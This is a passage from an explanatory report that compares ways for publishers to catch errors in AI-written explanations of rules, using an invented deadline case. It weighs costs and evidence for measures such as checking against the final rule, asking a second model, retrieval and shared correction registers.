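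With a shared correction notice, all publishers could learn that a particular statement is false and search their own archives for it. The closest existing example is the database of court filings. Outsiders can use it to study who makes such errors, as Stanford CIS did with 114 American cases involving lawyers. A register for explanations of rules would have to list false statements instead of offenders. Publishers might hesitate to report their own mistakes, and the register would help only after somebody had found the first error.

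Deliberately using a variety of tools has more evidence behind it, but only from benchmarks. Chen, for example, found a small gain from mixing models of similar quality. No one seems to have given different tools to different writers at a publisher and counted the errors in print. The twenty publishers in the deadline case already used three models from three companies, and it didn't help.

### Costs and the deadline case

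The table applies each measure to the invented deadline. The costs are rough, and most are inferences from studies that measured something else.

| Measure | Would it have caught 30 September? | Approximate cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing without opening the rule | No, because the date looks normal | Little beyond ordinary editing | Several experiments on related tasks |
| Comparing the date with the final rule | Probably; about three in four people caught a similar error | Under a minute per fact, plus finding the passage | One large experiment, not with editors |
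| Asking a second or third model | No | Less than a cent per question | Measured on benchmarks |
| Asking about the claim and its opposite | No | Two questions per model | Measured on benchmarks |
| Retrieval from the official text | Yes, if the tool finds the final rule and not the proposal | A subscription, or the work of maintaining an index | Measured, with mixed results |
| Checking that references exist | No | Cheap, apart from false alarms | Used in surveys, no trial with editors found |
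| Naming the model | No, but it might make a reader more careful | Almost nothing | Tests of readers' attention only |
| Naming an expert reviewer | Only if the reviewer reads the rule | An expert's time | Proposed |
| Shared correction notices | Only after someone finds the first error | Running a register | Proposed |
| Using a variety of models | No | Extra subscriptions | Measured on benchmarks, not at publishers |

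The cheapest checks fail to catch shared errors. Chen spent about $111 on a set of tests that produced more than 40,000 answers, which is less than a third of a cent per answer. For most publishers a second model costs practically nothing, and it may still be worth having for mistakes that only one model makes. But relying on it could make people worse at checking without it. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people who judged news items with help from a chatbot. They did better with the chatbot, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points.

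Reading the rule takes longer. Beck's participants took an average of 48 seconds to check a figure against a table already on their screen. At that speed, an explanation with thirty dates, thresholds and exceptions would take 24 minutes to check, more than twice the time the consultants saved by using GPT-4 on the task it got wrong. The comparison is loose, but it fits what fact-checkers said in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025). They had to check a complete AI draft so closely that it didn't save them much time. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) uses the phrase "AI tax" for this kind of extra work.

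Publishers could save time by sharing the work. If all twenty checked the same thirty facts separately, they would spend eight hours in total. One person could check them for everyone in 24 minutes, but if that person missed outdated dates 23% of the time, as Beck's participants did with comparable errors, there would be a 23% chance that every publisher printed 30 September. Three people checking separately would take 72 minutes in total, and all three would miss the error only about 1% of the time, provided their misses were independent. Beck's participants missed errors that require an understanding of the rules 69% of the time, and at that rate three independent checkers would all miss such an error about a third of the time.
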